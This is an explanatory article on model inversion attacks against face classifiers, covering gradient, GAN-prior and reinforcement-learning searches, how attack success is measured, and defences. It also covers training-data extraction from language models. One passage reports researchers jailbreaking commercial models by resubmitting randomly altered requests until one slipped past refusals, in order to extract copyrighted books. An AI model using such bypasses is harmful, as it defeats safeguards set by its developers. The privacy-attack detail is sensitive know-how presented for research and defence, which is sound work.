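# Model inversion and reinforcement-driven attacks on machine learning systems, and the defences needed beyond robustness training

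## What a trained model reveals when it answers

Model inversion is a privacy attack that uses a trained machine learning model to reconstruct a training record or, more often, a recognisable likeness of one. In a reinforcement-driven attack, a program learns how to search by trial and error, with rewards based on the responses of the model under attack (the target model). Some model inversion attacks are reinforcement-driven, but many are not.

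Model inversion and reinforcement-driven attacks both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Adversarial training, one of the field's better-established defences, makes a model withstand inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Model inversion is a different kind of threat, and an owner who wants to stop it must also consider other measures.

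### A face classifier and its answers

Suppose a company trains a classifier on private photographs of 1,000 people. The classifier is a program that takes a photograph and assigns it to one of the 1,000. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it identifies most photographs correctly. The company can then lock the photographs away, but the classifier still uses the parameters that the photographs shaped.

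Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained target models on 30,027 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and treated those photographs as private. They gave the attacker 30,000 photographs of other people from the same collection, so anything the attacker recovers about the 1,000 must come from the model. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) uses a similar setup, also with 1,000 CelebA identities, and gives the attacks under test the classifier's output probabilities.

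In its fullest version, the company's classifier returns 1,000 confidence scores for each photograph, one per person, each between 0 and 1. Person 412 might score 0.93 and person 88 might score 0.03, with the remaining 0.04 spread over everyone else. A more restricted version returns only the final label, "person 412".

An attacker can learn about a person's face by querying the model repeatedly, even though no single answer contains a picture. The attacker might narrow the jaw in the submitted image slightly. If the score for person 412 rises to 0.95, the change went in a useful direction; if it falls to 0.90, the attacker tries something else. *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies this sensitivity to small changes as a key enabler of model inversion, because it gives the attacker a signal to follow step by step. Fredrikson and colleagues had already recovered recognisable faces from confidence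 scores in 2015. Labels alone give a much coarser signal, since the answer stays "person 412" until a change is large enough to switch it to another name. The attacker can still estimate a useful direction by making many small changes and noting which ones flip the label.

### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends on the attacker's access to the model. Han and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker sees all the parameters, a black-box attacker sees only the confidence scores, and a label-only attacker sees only the final label.

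An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a gradient, which shows for every pixel at once how the score for person 412 would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Without the parameters, the attacker has to gather similar information through repeated queries. This is usually the case with commercial services. Han and colleagues give the example of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service whose parameters Amazon keeps private.

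An attacker who has a model's parameters may still be unable to use its gradient. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, ran a white-box attack on palmprint classifiers after rounding the models' internal numbers to 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. The attack had no effective gradient to follow because rounding turns a smooth slope into flat steps, so most of their experiments use attacks that need only labels or scores.

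In published comparisons, attacks with more access to the model are not always stronger. In their own tests on 64 by 64 pixel images, Han and colleagues found that their black-box attack outperformed the white-box attacks they compared it with. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cautions that such results compare new black-box and label-only attacks with older white-box ones that work at low resolution, and that recent high-resolution white-box attacks would probably win. That is a prediction, not a measured result, but it is reasonable because a white-box attacker can always ignore the parameters and do what a black-box attacker does.

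Researchers define these terms differently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Taken literally, that attacker already has the photographs and doesn't need model inversion. They use "black-box" both for attackers who see scores and for those who see only labels, and "gray-box" for the many cases of partial knowledge. Researchers also classify individual attacks differently. Han and colleagues class two well-known ones, GMI and KED-MI, as white-box, while *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* calls them black-box, on the ground that their core needs only the model's outputs. The three terms here follow Han and colleagues, but anyone comparing success rates across papers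 should check what the attacker was given.

### Four things an attacker might want

Several different attacks can begin with the same query to the same face classifier. They differ in what the attacker is after.

An attacker who uses model inversion to learn what a person looks like gets an image, but usually not one of the training photographs. Vassilev and colleagues say that the result resembles the training images but that the method cannot directly reproduce them. Liu and Zhu therefore use "recovery" for obtaining a representative image of a person and "reconstruction" for obtaining one specific input. The distinction does little to protect privacy in face recognition, since a good likeness is enough to identify someone. Model inversion can also reveal private information other than images. Fredrikson and colleagues first used it in pharmacogenetics, which relates drug treatment to a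 patient's genes, to infer sensitive genetic attributes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, classifies the inference of a single hidden attribute as partial inversion.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a photograph and wants to know whether the company trained the model on it. A simple version relies on the fact that training lowers the model's error on the training photographs. If the error on the attacker's photograph is unusually low, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data. Confirming membership alone can do real damage, for instance when the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease.

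Model extraction targets the classifier itself. The attacker submits many images, records the answers and uses them to build a working copy. *SoK* notes that, strictly speaking, this violates the model's confidentiality, not anyone's privacy. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, make the same distinction by classifying model inversion and membership inference as model-to-data attacks and extraction as a model-to-model attack.

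In practice, an attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can easily get around this by making a copy, whose parameters they can see. Liu and Zhu describe an attack called LOKT that trains substitute models using only the target's labels, then carries out white-box inversion on the substitutes. A company that returns only labels therefore makes the attacker's work harder but does not rule out gradient-based methods.

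Unlike the other attacks, evasion teaches the attacker nothing about the faces of the 1,000 people. The attacker gets only an altered input that makes the model give a wrong answer. In one demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers printed a pair of eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for somebody else. Cruder methods are common outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state workforce agencies, some with masks or deepfakes and some with pictures of other people. An evasion attacker may not need to query the target much. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes attackers who prepare altered images on a different model and hope that the images will also fool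 the target.

Vassilev and colleagues therefore classify evasion as a violation of integrity, meaning that the system makes decisions it should not make, and the other three attacks as violations of privacy.

### Reinforcement learning as a way of searching

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of choices. In each state, the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. After many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The agent needs only the reward and doesn't have to be told which action was correct. This suits an attacker who can't look inside the target model but can always get another answer from it.

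In an attack on the face classifier, the state is the current candidate face, and an action changes it. The reward is high when the classifier gives the new face a high score for person 412. Han and colleagues built an attack like this, in which the agent chooses a latent vector rather than individual pixels. A separate network, the generator, turns this list of numbers into a realistic face. The agent trains over 40,000 attempts. *PPO-MI* (2025) uses another reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, for the same goal and is intended to need fewer queries.

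The reward determines what the agent learns to do. An agent rewarded for raising the score for person 412 performs model inversion. With much the same code, it learns evasion if the reward comes whenever the classifier gives the wrong name to a photograph that a human would still recognise. Vassilev and colleagues also mention model extraction, where reinforcement learning trains a strategy for choosing queries so that the attacker needs fewer of them. "Reinforcement-driven" therefore describes how an attack searches, not whether it threatens the confidentiality of the photographs or the correctness of the classifier's decisions.

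A defence that makes wrong names rare takes away the evasion agent's reward, but it does not protect against the inversion agent, which uses the scores the classifier gives when it is working properly.

### Adversarial training and three further measures

Adversarial training is the main measure of that sort. The developer takes training photographs, alters them slightly so that the current model gets them wrong, and adds them to the training data with their correct names. The developer then trains the model further on the enlarged set, prepares new alterations against the improved model, and repeats the process. According to Vassilev and colleagues, stronger attacks during training make the model more resilient, but the process takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. If this works, the model still identifies person 412 correctly when somebody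 has tampered with the image.

Adversarial training is not designed to hide what person 412 looks like. In a draft list of the ten main risks to machine learning systems, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023) recommends it against manipulated inputs but does not include it in the advice on model inversion. Adversarial training may also increase the risk of membership inference. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which reviews attacks on the cameras and image models of self-driving cars, reports that adversarially trained models are particularly vulnerable to this attack and that they leak more as they become more robust. Model inversion is a separate attack and needs its own evidence, but the finding shows that hardening a model against one threat can make it more vulnerable to another.

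Three further measures are each meant to disrupt a different step of the attack. The simplest is to block outside access. An attacker without the parameters has to query the model, and OWASP's *Input threats* puts the typical number of queries in the thousands for both evasion and model inversion when the attacker knows nothing about the model. Blocking outside queries prevents this search, but it doesn't help once someone has stolen the parameters.

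Training with differential privacy changes the model rather than the connection to it, by placing a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. However many queries an attacker makes, the answers should depend only weakly on any single photograph. The limit addresses neural networks' tendency to memorise their training data, which Vassilev and colleagues say partly explains why reconstruction succeeds. They also point out that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, where the thing to protect is the model rather than the data.

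The remaining proposal is to change the model's parameters often, so that the attacker has no fixed target to learn. A policy that an agent has trained on one day's answers may fit the next day's model badly. OWASP's draft also recommends regular retraining against model inversion, but the reason it gives is garbled. It says retraining keeps the leaked information from becoming outdated, which would help the attacker. The moving target is a better argument, but a retrained model has usually learned from the same photographs as the old one, so the face of person 412 is still there to recover.

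## How model inversion reconstructs training data

### Climbing the confidence score

In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart showed how to get a face out of a recognition model, starting from little more than a person's name. Their attack treats the picture as the unknown. For a chosen person c, it looks for the image x that minimises

cost(x) = 1 − f_c(x),

where f_c(x) is the model's confidence score for person c when it receives image x. The cost is close to 0 when the model is sure it sees that person. The attacker computes the gradient, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats until the cost stops falling. Developers train networks in much the same way, except that they hold the images fixed and adjust the parameters.

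*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, lists the three kinds of network in the study. Softmax regression computes scores directly from pixels, a multilayer perceptron adds intermediate calculations, and a stacked denoising autoencoder first learns to compress images and remove noise from them. All three are small by current standards.

Fredrikson and colleagues showed online workers the reconstructed faces next to a line-up of real photographs and asked them to pick the match. The more skilled workers chose correctly up to 95% of the time, but this somewhat overstates the attack's success because it leaves out the less skilled workers. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes the recovered faces as blurry and hardly recognisable, and adds that the quality tended to fall on more complex networks. Both can be true, because a blurry face can be enough to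 pick one person out of a handful of photographs and still be useless for identifying a stranger.

Fredrikson and colleagues also tried a simple countermeasure: rounding the scores before releasing them. Suppose a small change to the image raises the score from 0.9312 to 0.9315. If the model reports 0.93 both times, an attacker who estimates the gradient from the scores gets zero and can't tell how to improve the image. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) accepts that reasonable rounding can stop a gradient-based attack completely, but gets around it with random search, which needs no gradient. The resulting faces closely resembled the targets on 17 facial characteristics, as measured by an independent face recognition system. Rounding also does nothing against an attacker who has the model's parameters and can compute the scores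 at full precision.

### Why searching over pixels fails on deep networks

The 2015 attack fails on deep networks, which have many layers and now do most face recognition. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three of them and measured an attack accuracy of zero on each, meaning that a separate classifier assigned none of the reconstructions to the intended person. The target models did assign the images to the right people, although a human would have seen only meaningless patterns.

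A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and most combinations of them look like static. The cost function doesn't require the image to look like a face, so the search can settle on any pattern that produces a high score. The function also has many local minima, where every small change raises the cost although much better images exist elsewhere, and the search tends to get stuck in one. The resulting image resembles the altered images used for evasion, in that it deceives the model and gives the attacker no information about the person.

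### Restricting the search to realistic faces

Zhang and colleagues overcame this by searching over the inputs of a generator. The attacker first collects public photographs of faces, which can be unnamed and need not show anyone from the private set. The attacker then uses them to train a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator G turns a latent vector z into an image, and the discriminator D scores how real an image looks. As D gets better at detecting fakes, G has to produce more convincing faces. Zhang and colleagues also reward G for faces that produce different activations in the target model's inner layers, because the search relies on differences in the target model's response to choose between faces.

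The attacker now picks a target, say person 412 from the face classifier described earlier, and draws a random z. The first face will probably look nothing like person 412 and score close to zero. The attacker calculates how the score would respond to a change in each number in z, adjusts z accordingly, generates a new face and repeats. The search is for the vector ẑ that solves

ẑ = argmin_z [ L_prior(z) + λ L_id(z) ],

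L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)),  L_id(z) = −log C(G(z)),

where C(G(z)) is the probability that the target model gives person 412 for the generated face. L_prior is the realism term, and it falls as the discriminator finds the image more convincing. L_id is the identity term, which falls as the target model becomes more certain of the person. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues used 100, so that raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.93 cuts the weighted identity term from about 460 to about 7. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

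This version needs white-box access, because the gradient has to pass back through the target model to z. An attacker who sees only the outputs must find z another way, such as with the reinforcement learning described earlier.

With 1,000 private identities from CelebA, attack accuracy rose from zero to 28% against VGG16, an older image network, 44% against the deeper ResNet-152 and 46% against face.evoLVe, a specialised face recognition network. For face.evoLVe, the right person was among the separate classifier's top five guesses 76% of the time. The attacker does not need a large public collection. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in it from 1,000 to 100, accuracy fell by only six or seven percentage points. Switching to a collection with a different mix of images, including more sunglasses, lowered accuracy by over 20 points, though aligning and cropping the faces recovered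 much of the loss.

More capable classifiers were easier to invert, and Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why. If one model draws more predictive power from the sensitive features than another does, for every label, then an attacker can infer those features more accurately from the first model. For example, a classifier that recognises person 412 by the shape of their nose must have learned something about that nose. The proof assumes that the attacker already has a good estimate of what faces in general look like, which the generator provides.

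### What the Plug-and-Play attack changed

Several earlier attacks tailored the generator to one target model and worked on small, closely cropped faces. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) reused StyleGAN2, a publicly available generator, against several face classifiers. The generator produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. With a smaller version of it, the attack produced 200 images in about five minutes on a single graphics processor.

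They also dropped the realism term. That term keeps the images close to the public photographs, but the attacker wants to move them towards the private ones, which may be framed and lit differently. Without it, only the generator keeps the images realistic.

The most consequential change was to the identity term. The version that Zhang and colleagues used is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the right answer. Write y for the target model's score for the chosen person and o for the raw output, or logit, from which the model computes that score. The derivative of the loss with respect to o is

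∂L/∂o = y − 1.

The gradient vanishes as the model becomes confident. At a score of 0.10 the derivative is −0.90, and at 0.99 it is −0.01, so the signal for changing the image is 90 times weaker. Most visible changes to the face therefore happen early, and the search stalls once the score is high. This is a problem because a high score does not guarantee a good likeness. Struppek and colleagues saw earlier attacks capture a beard or a pair of glasses but miss the rest of the face.

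Their replacement is the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)] ).

Here u is the model's list of logits, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is the ideal answer, with 0.9999 for the chosen person and 0 for everybody else. Both lie inside a ball of radius 1, and v lies almost on its surface. Near the surface the denominator approaches zero, so even a small gap between u and v counts as a long distance. The search therefore still has a usable gradient when the score is already high, and can keep correcting the face.

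The attack also guards against meaningless images in two other ways. At every step, it randomly crops the generated face before passing it to the target model, so a pattern that works only in one exact position is of little use. After the search, it applies 100 random crops to each finished image, averages the scores, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring images out of 200 for each person. This selection requires no photograph of the person. Struppek and colleagues found that misleading images that had scored close to 1 could drop to nearly 0 when tested with these crops.

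They then removed or altered one component at a time, attacking a network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of actors:

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 93.95% |
| No random cropping during the search | 92.48% |
| No selection of promising starting points | 90.25% |
| No final selection | 80.46% |
| Discriminator term added | 79.43% |
| Cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré distance | 76.02% |

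The 93.95% applies to the images kept in the final selection. Before that selection, about one in five reconstructions failed. Accuracy against the same kind of network fell to 75% on FaceScrub and 37% on CelebA when the generator was trained on faces in works of art.

Even so, the Plug-and-Play attack outperformed its predecessors on a smaller FaceScrub classifier, where it scored 88%, compared with 62% for the next best attack and 13% for that of Zhang and colleagues. Stronger attacks are possible. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) raised attack accuracy against an undefended ResNet-152 from 82% to 97% by changing the loss and the step size.

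### Measuring success

Zhang and colleagues report a measure that compares a reconstruction with the real photograph pixel by pixel, but they warn against relying on it, because a face shifted slightly to the left scores poorly even though it is still recognisable.

Attack accuracy avoids this problem by using a second classifier to identify the person in the reconstructed image. This classifier must be accurate, and it must differ from the target model, which would also recognise patterns that merely fool it as the person. The one Zhang and colleagues used on CelebA correctly identified 96% of real photographs.

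Researchers usually add a feature distance. A face recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers describing the face, and the closer two lists are, the more similar the faces. Struppek and colleagues used a separate network, FaceNet, to measure how far each reconstruction lay from the nearest training photograph of the same person. The average distance in their FaceScrub attacks was about 0.72, compared with a baseline of 0.63 for the real photographs, so the reconstructions were nearly as close to the training photographs as real photographs were to each other.

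Both measures use a neural network to judge reconstructions, and Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that its judgement can be badly wrong. They collected reconstructions that did not look like the intended person and ran them through the kind of classifier that researchers use to compute attack accuracy. The classifier identified 89% of them as the intended person in one setup and almost 98% in another. As a control, they paired ordinary photographs of strangers with randomly chosen names, and the same classifiers classified fewer than 1% as matches.

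The second classifier is usually trained on the same private photographs and for the same task as the target model, so it tends to make the same errors. If a search exploits one of these errors to raise the target's score, the second classifier will often accept the resulting image too. This can greatly inflate published figures. If 60 of 100 reconstructions were real likenesses and the classifier accepted all of them plus 89% of the other 40, the reported attack accuracy would be about 96%.

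Ho and colleagues propose replacing the classifier with a multimodal language model, a general-purpose system that can compare pictures. Using it, they found high false-positive rates across 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, also use models that combine vision and language, but keep to broad categories such as types of vehicle because they consider these models weaker at fine distinctions. Telling faces apart requires very fine distinctions, so the correction by Ho and colleagues is only as reliable as their model's ability to make them.

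Measured attack accuracy can also be too low. Smith and colleagues scored one set of reconstructions with two classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The ordinary classifier recognised 43% of the faces, and the adversarially trained one recognised 90%. The target model had also been adversarially trained, and the second classifier gave more weight to the visible facial structure that such models tend to reveal. Neither figure is the true accuracy, and a single attack accuracy figure should carry a wide margin of error in both directions.

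Struppek and colleagues call for measures that include human judges, who seem the natural check on reconstructions. But few studies have repeated anything like the 2015 line-up. Shumaker and colleagues give some of the reasons: reconstructions can be hard to interpret, people disagree about them, and nobody can look through the output of thousands of attacks.

### Whose face is it?

A sceptic could accept these measurements and still doubt that the attack reveals training data. The generator was trained on thousands of public faces, so perhaps it just produces one that fits the label. And if the result is only an average of the images under one label, it may not expose any individual photograph.

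Zhang and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether the attack draws on the target model or only on the public data. As in the experiments of Han and colleagues, nobody in the public set appears in the private one. A version of the attack that used the public data but not the target model produced realistic faces, with an attack accuracy of 0%. In another experiment, the generator learned from handwritten digits 0 to 4 and blends of them, while the target model had learned only 5 to 9. The attack still reached 80% accuracy, so the information that singles out the target has to come from the target model.

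Some of the reconstruction comes from the generator, though. When the attacker already has a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out, the attack reaches 34% without the target model, because the rest of the photograph reveals a good deal. The full attack reaches 78% to 82%, and only the difference is due to the target model. The generator also fills in details that the classifier doesn't use. Struppek and colleagues point out that StyleGAN2 adds backgrounds that the training photographs never had. The same can happen within the face, since a classifier needs only enough features to tell one person from the others and may never have learned the rest. A reconstruction can therefore have the right eyes and the wrong chin, and the image doesn't show which features are accurate.

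The objection that model inversion recovers only averages is mostly accurate. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes current attacks as attempts to infer the characteristics of a whole class, whereas the 2015 attacks tried to reconstruct individual training examples. How much this protects people depends on what the class contains. In face recognition it protects them very little, because each class is one person. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a model that sorts chest X-rays by disease, and a second classifier recognised the disease in 71% of the reconstructions. But an image typical of hundreds of patients with the same condition doesn't identify any of them.

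*Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that also tries to recover the variety within a class. The attack learns a distribution of latent vectors for each class, and on faces and chest X-rays it produced more diverse and more accurate images than earlier methods. This weakens the objection that model inversion recovers only an average image of each class, but it does not establish that any image matches a particular patient's scan.

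### Recovering memorised text from language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An attacker can look for training data by letting the model generate text, although it has no output labelled "person 412" whose score the attacker could try to raise. If the model has memorised a passage, it may reproduce it word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which a researcher takes 100 tokens known to be in the training data, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success only if it produces the other 50 exactly.

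Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that exact matching misses most of what leaks. They looked for alignment data, the curated examples developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, behave safely or solve mathematical problems. Developers format these examples with a chat template, a set of markers that usually first appear at this late stage of training. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, with only the template's opening markers. They generated a million samples this way and searched the 939,000 examples from one training stage for the closest match to each.

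One sample reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question and solution but different wrong answers. A character-by-character comparison gave it a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text. A comparison of meaning, using numerical representations of the two texts, gave 0.99. By the paper's conservative estimate, string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

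School mathematics is formulaic, so a model could produce a near-copy of an exercise without having memorised it. This explanation works less well for a second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which repeated some questions from its reinforcement learning stage verbatim. Barbero and colleagues also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples. It roughly matched one trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks, though it did clearly worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). Such extraction mainly threatens a developer's competitive advantage. The method requires control over the chat template, which developers of closed models do not normally give to users.

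An attacker who has the parameters can also work from those alone. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares the parameters of a published base model with those of a version trained further on undisclosed text. The difference shows the direction in which the extra training moved them. The method then calculates how training on each document in a large public collection would change the base model's parameters, and selects a set of documents whose combined effect is in the same direction.

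One test used a model that sorts news articles into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 documents chosen by the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. On film reviews, with two categories, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%. The chosen documents can partly substitute for the training data even if they are entirely different from the originals. On the paper's measure of similarity between datasets, they were barely closer to the real texts than a random choice, so the method is so far a weak privacy attack on individual records.

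Ahmed and colleagues recovered far more verbatim text, and from commercial products. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' paid developer APIs, which returned text but no probabilities. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply contained a long enough stretch of the true text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended or they reached their query limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. The researchers had to jailbreak the other two by submitting many randomly altered versions of the request until one got past the safeguards.

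The researchers measured the proportion of the book that each model reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 258 jailbreak attempts, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Grok 3. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score was 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies.

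*Harry Potter* was also an exceptional case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorised heavily, but most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. Famous books probably appear many times in the training data, both in full and in quotation, and a private letter that appears once would be much harder to recover this way. The attacker also has to know how the text begins. The companies learned of the findings on September 9, 2025, and the procedure still worked on some systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended in December.

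## Searching with reinforcement learning when only the outputs are visible

### Searching without a gradient

The attacks by Zhang et al. and Struppek et al. need the target model's parameters to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker who gets a score of 0.02 for person 412 from the model knows that the face is wrong, but not which numbers in the latent vector to change.

An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time and querying the model after each change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, searched over latent vectors of 512 numbers. At that size, each step would take 512 queries, and the 1,500 steps that Zhang and colleagues ran would take 768,000. Changing many numbers at once in random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

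Another option is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of latent vectors, drops those whose faces score badly, and mixes and alters the rest to form the next generation. The 2022 attack MIRROR works this way. BREP-MI, also from 2022, needs only labels, which it uses to estimate a promising direction, but it can't start until it has a face that the target model assigns to the right person, and random sampling may never produce one. When Li and colleagues put 20,000 generated faces through a classifier trained on 8,631 people, it assigned no faces to about two-thirds of those people.

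Han and colleagues noted that MIRROR, despite having access to scores, did worse than BREP-MI, and that BREP-MI could take an unpredictable number of queries to get started. They proposed using reinforcement learning to make better use of the scores from any starting point. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses a similar search for evasion.

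### States, actions and a single step

In the design of Han and colleagues, the state s is a latent vector. Each attempt, or episode, starts from a random one, with every number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The agent takes s as input and returns an action a, which they call a guidance vector. It has the same length as s, so the generator can turn it into a face too. The next state is a mixture of the two:

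s′ = αs + (1 − α)a.

With α = 0.97, the agent moves the old vector 3% of the way towards the guidance vector. With α = 0, it replaces the old vector with the guidance vector.

The guidance vector is a destination, not a displacement such as one square to the left, which is what path-finding programs usually choose. Han and colleagues argue that displacements work badly here because the latent space has many dimensions and no edges. The starting points are therefore widely scattered, and the agent explores only a small area around each. It then fails to learn a stable policy or gets stuck on a mediocre face. An agent that chooses a destination can reach any part of the space in one action.

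When α, the diversity factor, is high, the random starting point still shapes the final face, so the agent has to learn to reach many different faces that all score well for person 412, whereas at zero it only needs to find one. In tests with 1,000 generated images per agent, a higher α gave more varied images but lower attack accuracy.

The main experiments used α = 0 and allowed one step per episode, which makes the search simpler than in the general design. The agent receives a random vector, chooses a latent vector, gets a reward for the resulting face and starts again. The starting vector has no effect on the reward, so an ideal policy would choose the same latent vector every time. This is a bandit problem, in which each choice brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect the next one, so the agent only has to learn which latent vectors earn high rewards and doesn't need to plan a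 sequence of steps.

Han and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses two kinds of neural network. The actor chooses the guidance vector, and the critic learns from up to a million stored attempts to predict the reward for that choice. The attacker has full access to the critic, so they can compute its gradient and use that to adjust the actor toward choices with higher predicted rewards. The critic becomes a rough substitute for the part of the target model that the attacker cannot see. The algorithm also rewards the agent for varying its choices, which discourages it from settling on one too early.

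### The reward

The reward has three parts. Write T_y(x) for the target model's confidence that image x shows the chosen person y, and T_i(x) for its confidence in some other person i. Then

r₁ = log T_y(G(s′)),

r₂ = log T_y(G(a)),

r₃ = log max{ε, T_y(G(s′)) − max_{i≠y} T_i(G(s′))},

R = 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 8r₃.

The state score r₁ rises as the model becomes more confident that the new face shows the right person. It is the identity term of Zhang and colleagues with the sign reversed. The action score r₂ applies the same test to the face that the guidance vector would produce alone. The third score, r₃, uses the logarithm of the chosen person's lead over the closest rival. It heavily penalises a face that could be either person 412 or person 88, because such a face lacks whatever distinguishes them. The logarithm is undefined when the lead is zero or negative, so Han and colleagues replace any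 lead below ε = 10⁻⁷ with ε.

When α = 0, s′ and a are the same vector, so r₁ and r₂ are equal. Suppose the agent proposes a face that scores 0.6 for person 412 and 0.2 for the runner-up. With natural logarithms, the reward is

R = 4 log 0.6 + 8 log 0.4 ≈ −2.0 − 7.3 ≈ −9.4.

Another face scores 0.1 for person 412 and 0.5 for somebody else. The lead is negative, so ε takes its place:

R = 4 log 0.1 + 8 log 10⁻⁷ ≈ −9.2 − 128.9 ≈ −138.

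The best possible reward is 0, for a face that the model assigns to person 412 with complete confidence. The following cases show where the reward changes most:

| Score for person 412 | Highest other score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.03 | −1.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | −9.4 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | −41.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | −133.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −138.2 |

The agent learns from the difference between −9.4 and −138 to try more latent vectors like the one that produced the better face. Over thousands of attempts, the critic learns which regions of the latent space give high rewards, and the actor shifts its choices towards them.

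While someone else has the highest score, r₃ stays at its floor no matter how close person 412 is. The agent still gets some guidance from r₁ and r₂, which together add 9.2 points when the score for person 412 rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The largest gain comes when person 412 takes the lead. In the table, a shift of 0.01 in each of the two scores then adds about 92 points. After that, the reward keeps rising as the lead widens.

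The reward doesn't measure whether the image looks like a face. The generator usually produces faces, but only from latent vectors similar to those used in its training, and the agent can choose others.

### Results against face classifiers

In 2023, Han and colleagues tested the attack on three target models trained on the 1,000 private CelebA identities described earlier. The models correctly identified 88% to 91% of ordinary test photographs. In the table, GMI is Zhang and colleagues' attack, and KED-MI is a later white-box attack that also uses the target model while training its generator.

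| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | White-box | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| KED-MI | White-box | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| MIRROR (genetic search) | Black-box | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Black-box | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| BREP-MI | Label-only | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |

The reinforcement-driven attack beat genetic search by more than 20 percentage points on every network, and on two of the three it also beat KED-MI, which had access to the model's parameters. At the time, this was good evidence that hiding the parameters offered little protection if the model still returned its scores. The absolute figures are less certain, because GMI reached only 30% against ResNet-152 in this comparison, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 44% with the same network design and number of CelebA identities.

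The attack's success depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Han and colleagues repeated the attack on Face.evoLVe with two alternatives to soft actor-critic, which had reached 79.3%. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older actor-critic method, reached 38.0%, and TD3, a refinement that uses two critics to avoid overestimating rewards, reached 67.7%. They attributed soft actor-critic's advantage to its tolerance of noise, since small changes in a latent vector can cause large changes in the score. DDPG also did worse than genetic search, the method reinforcement learning was meant to replace, which had reached 53.0% on the same network.

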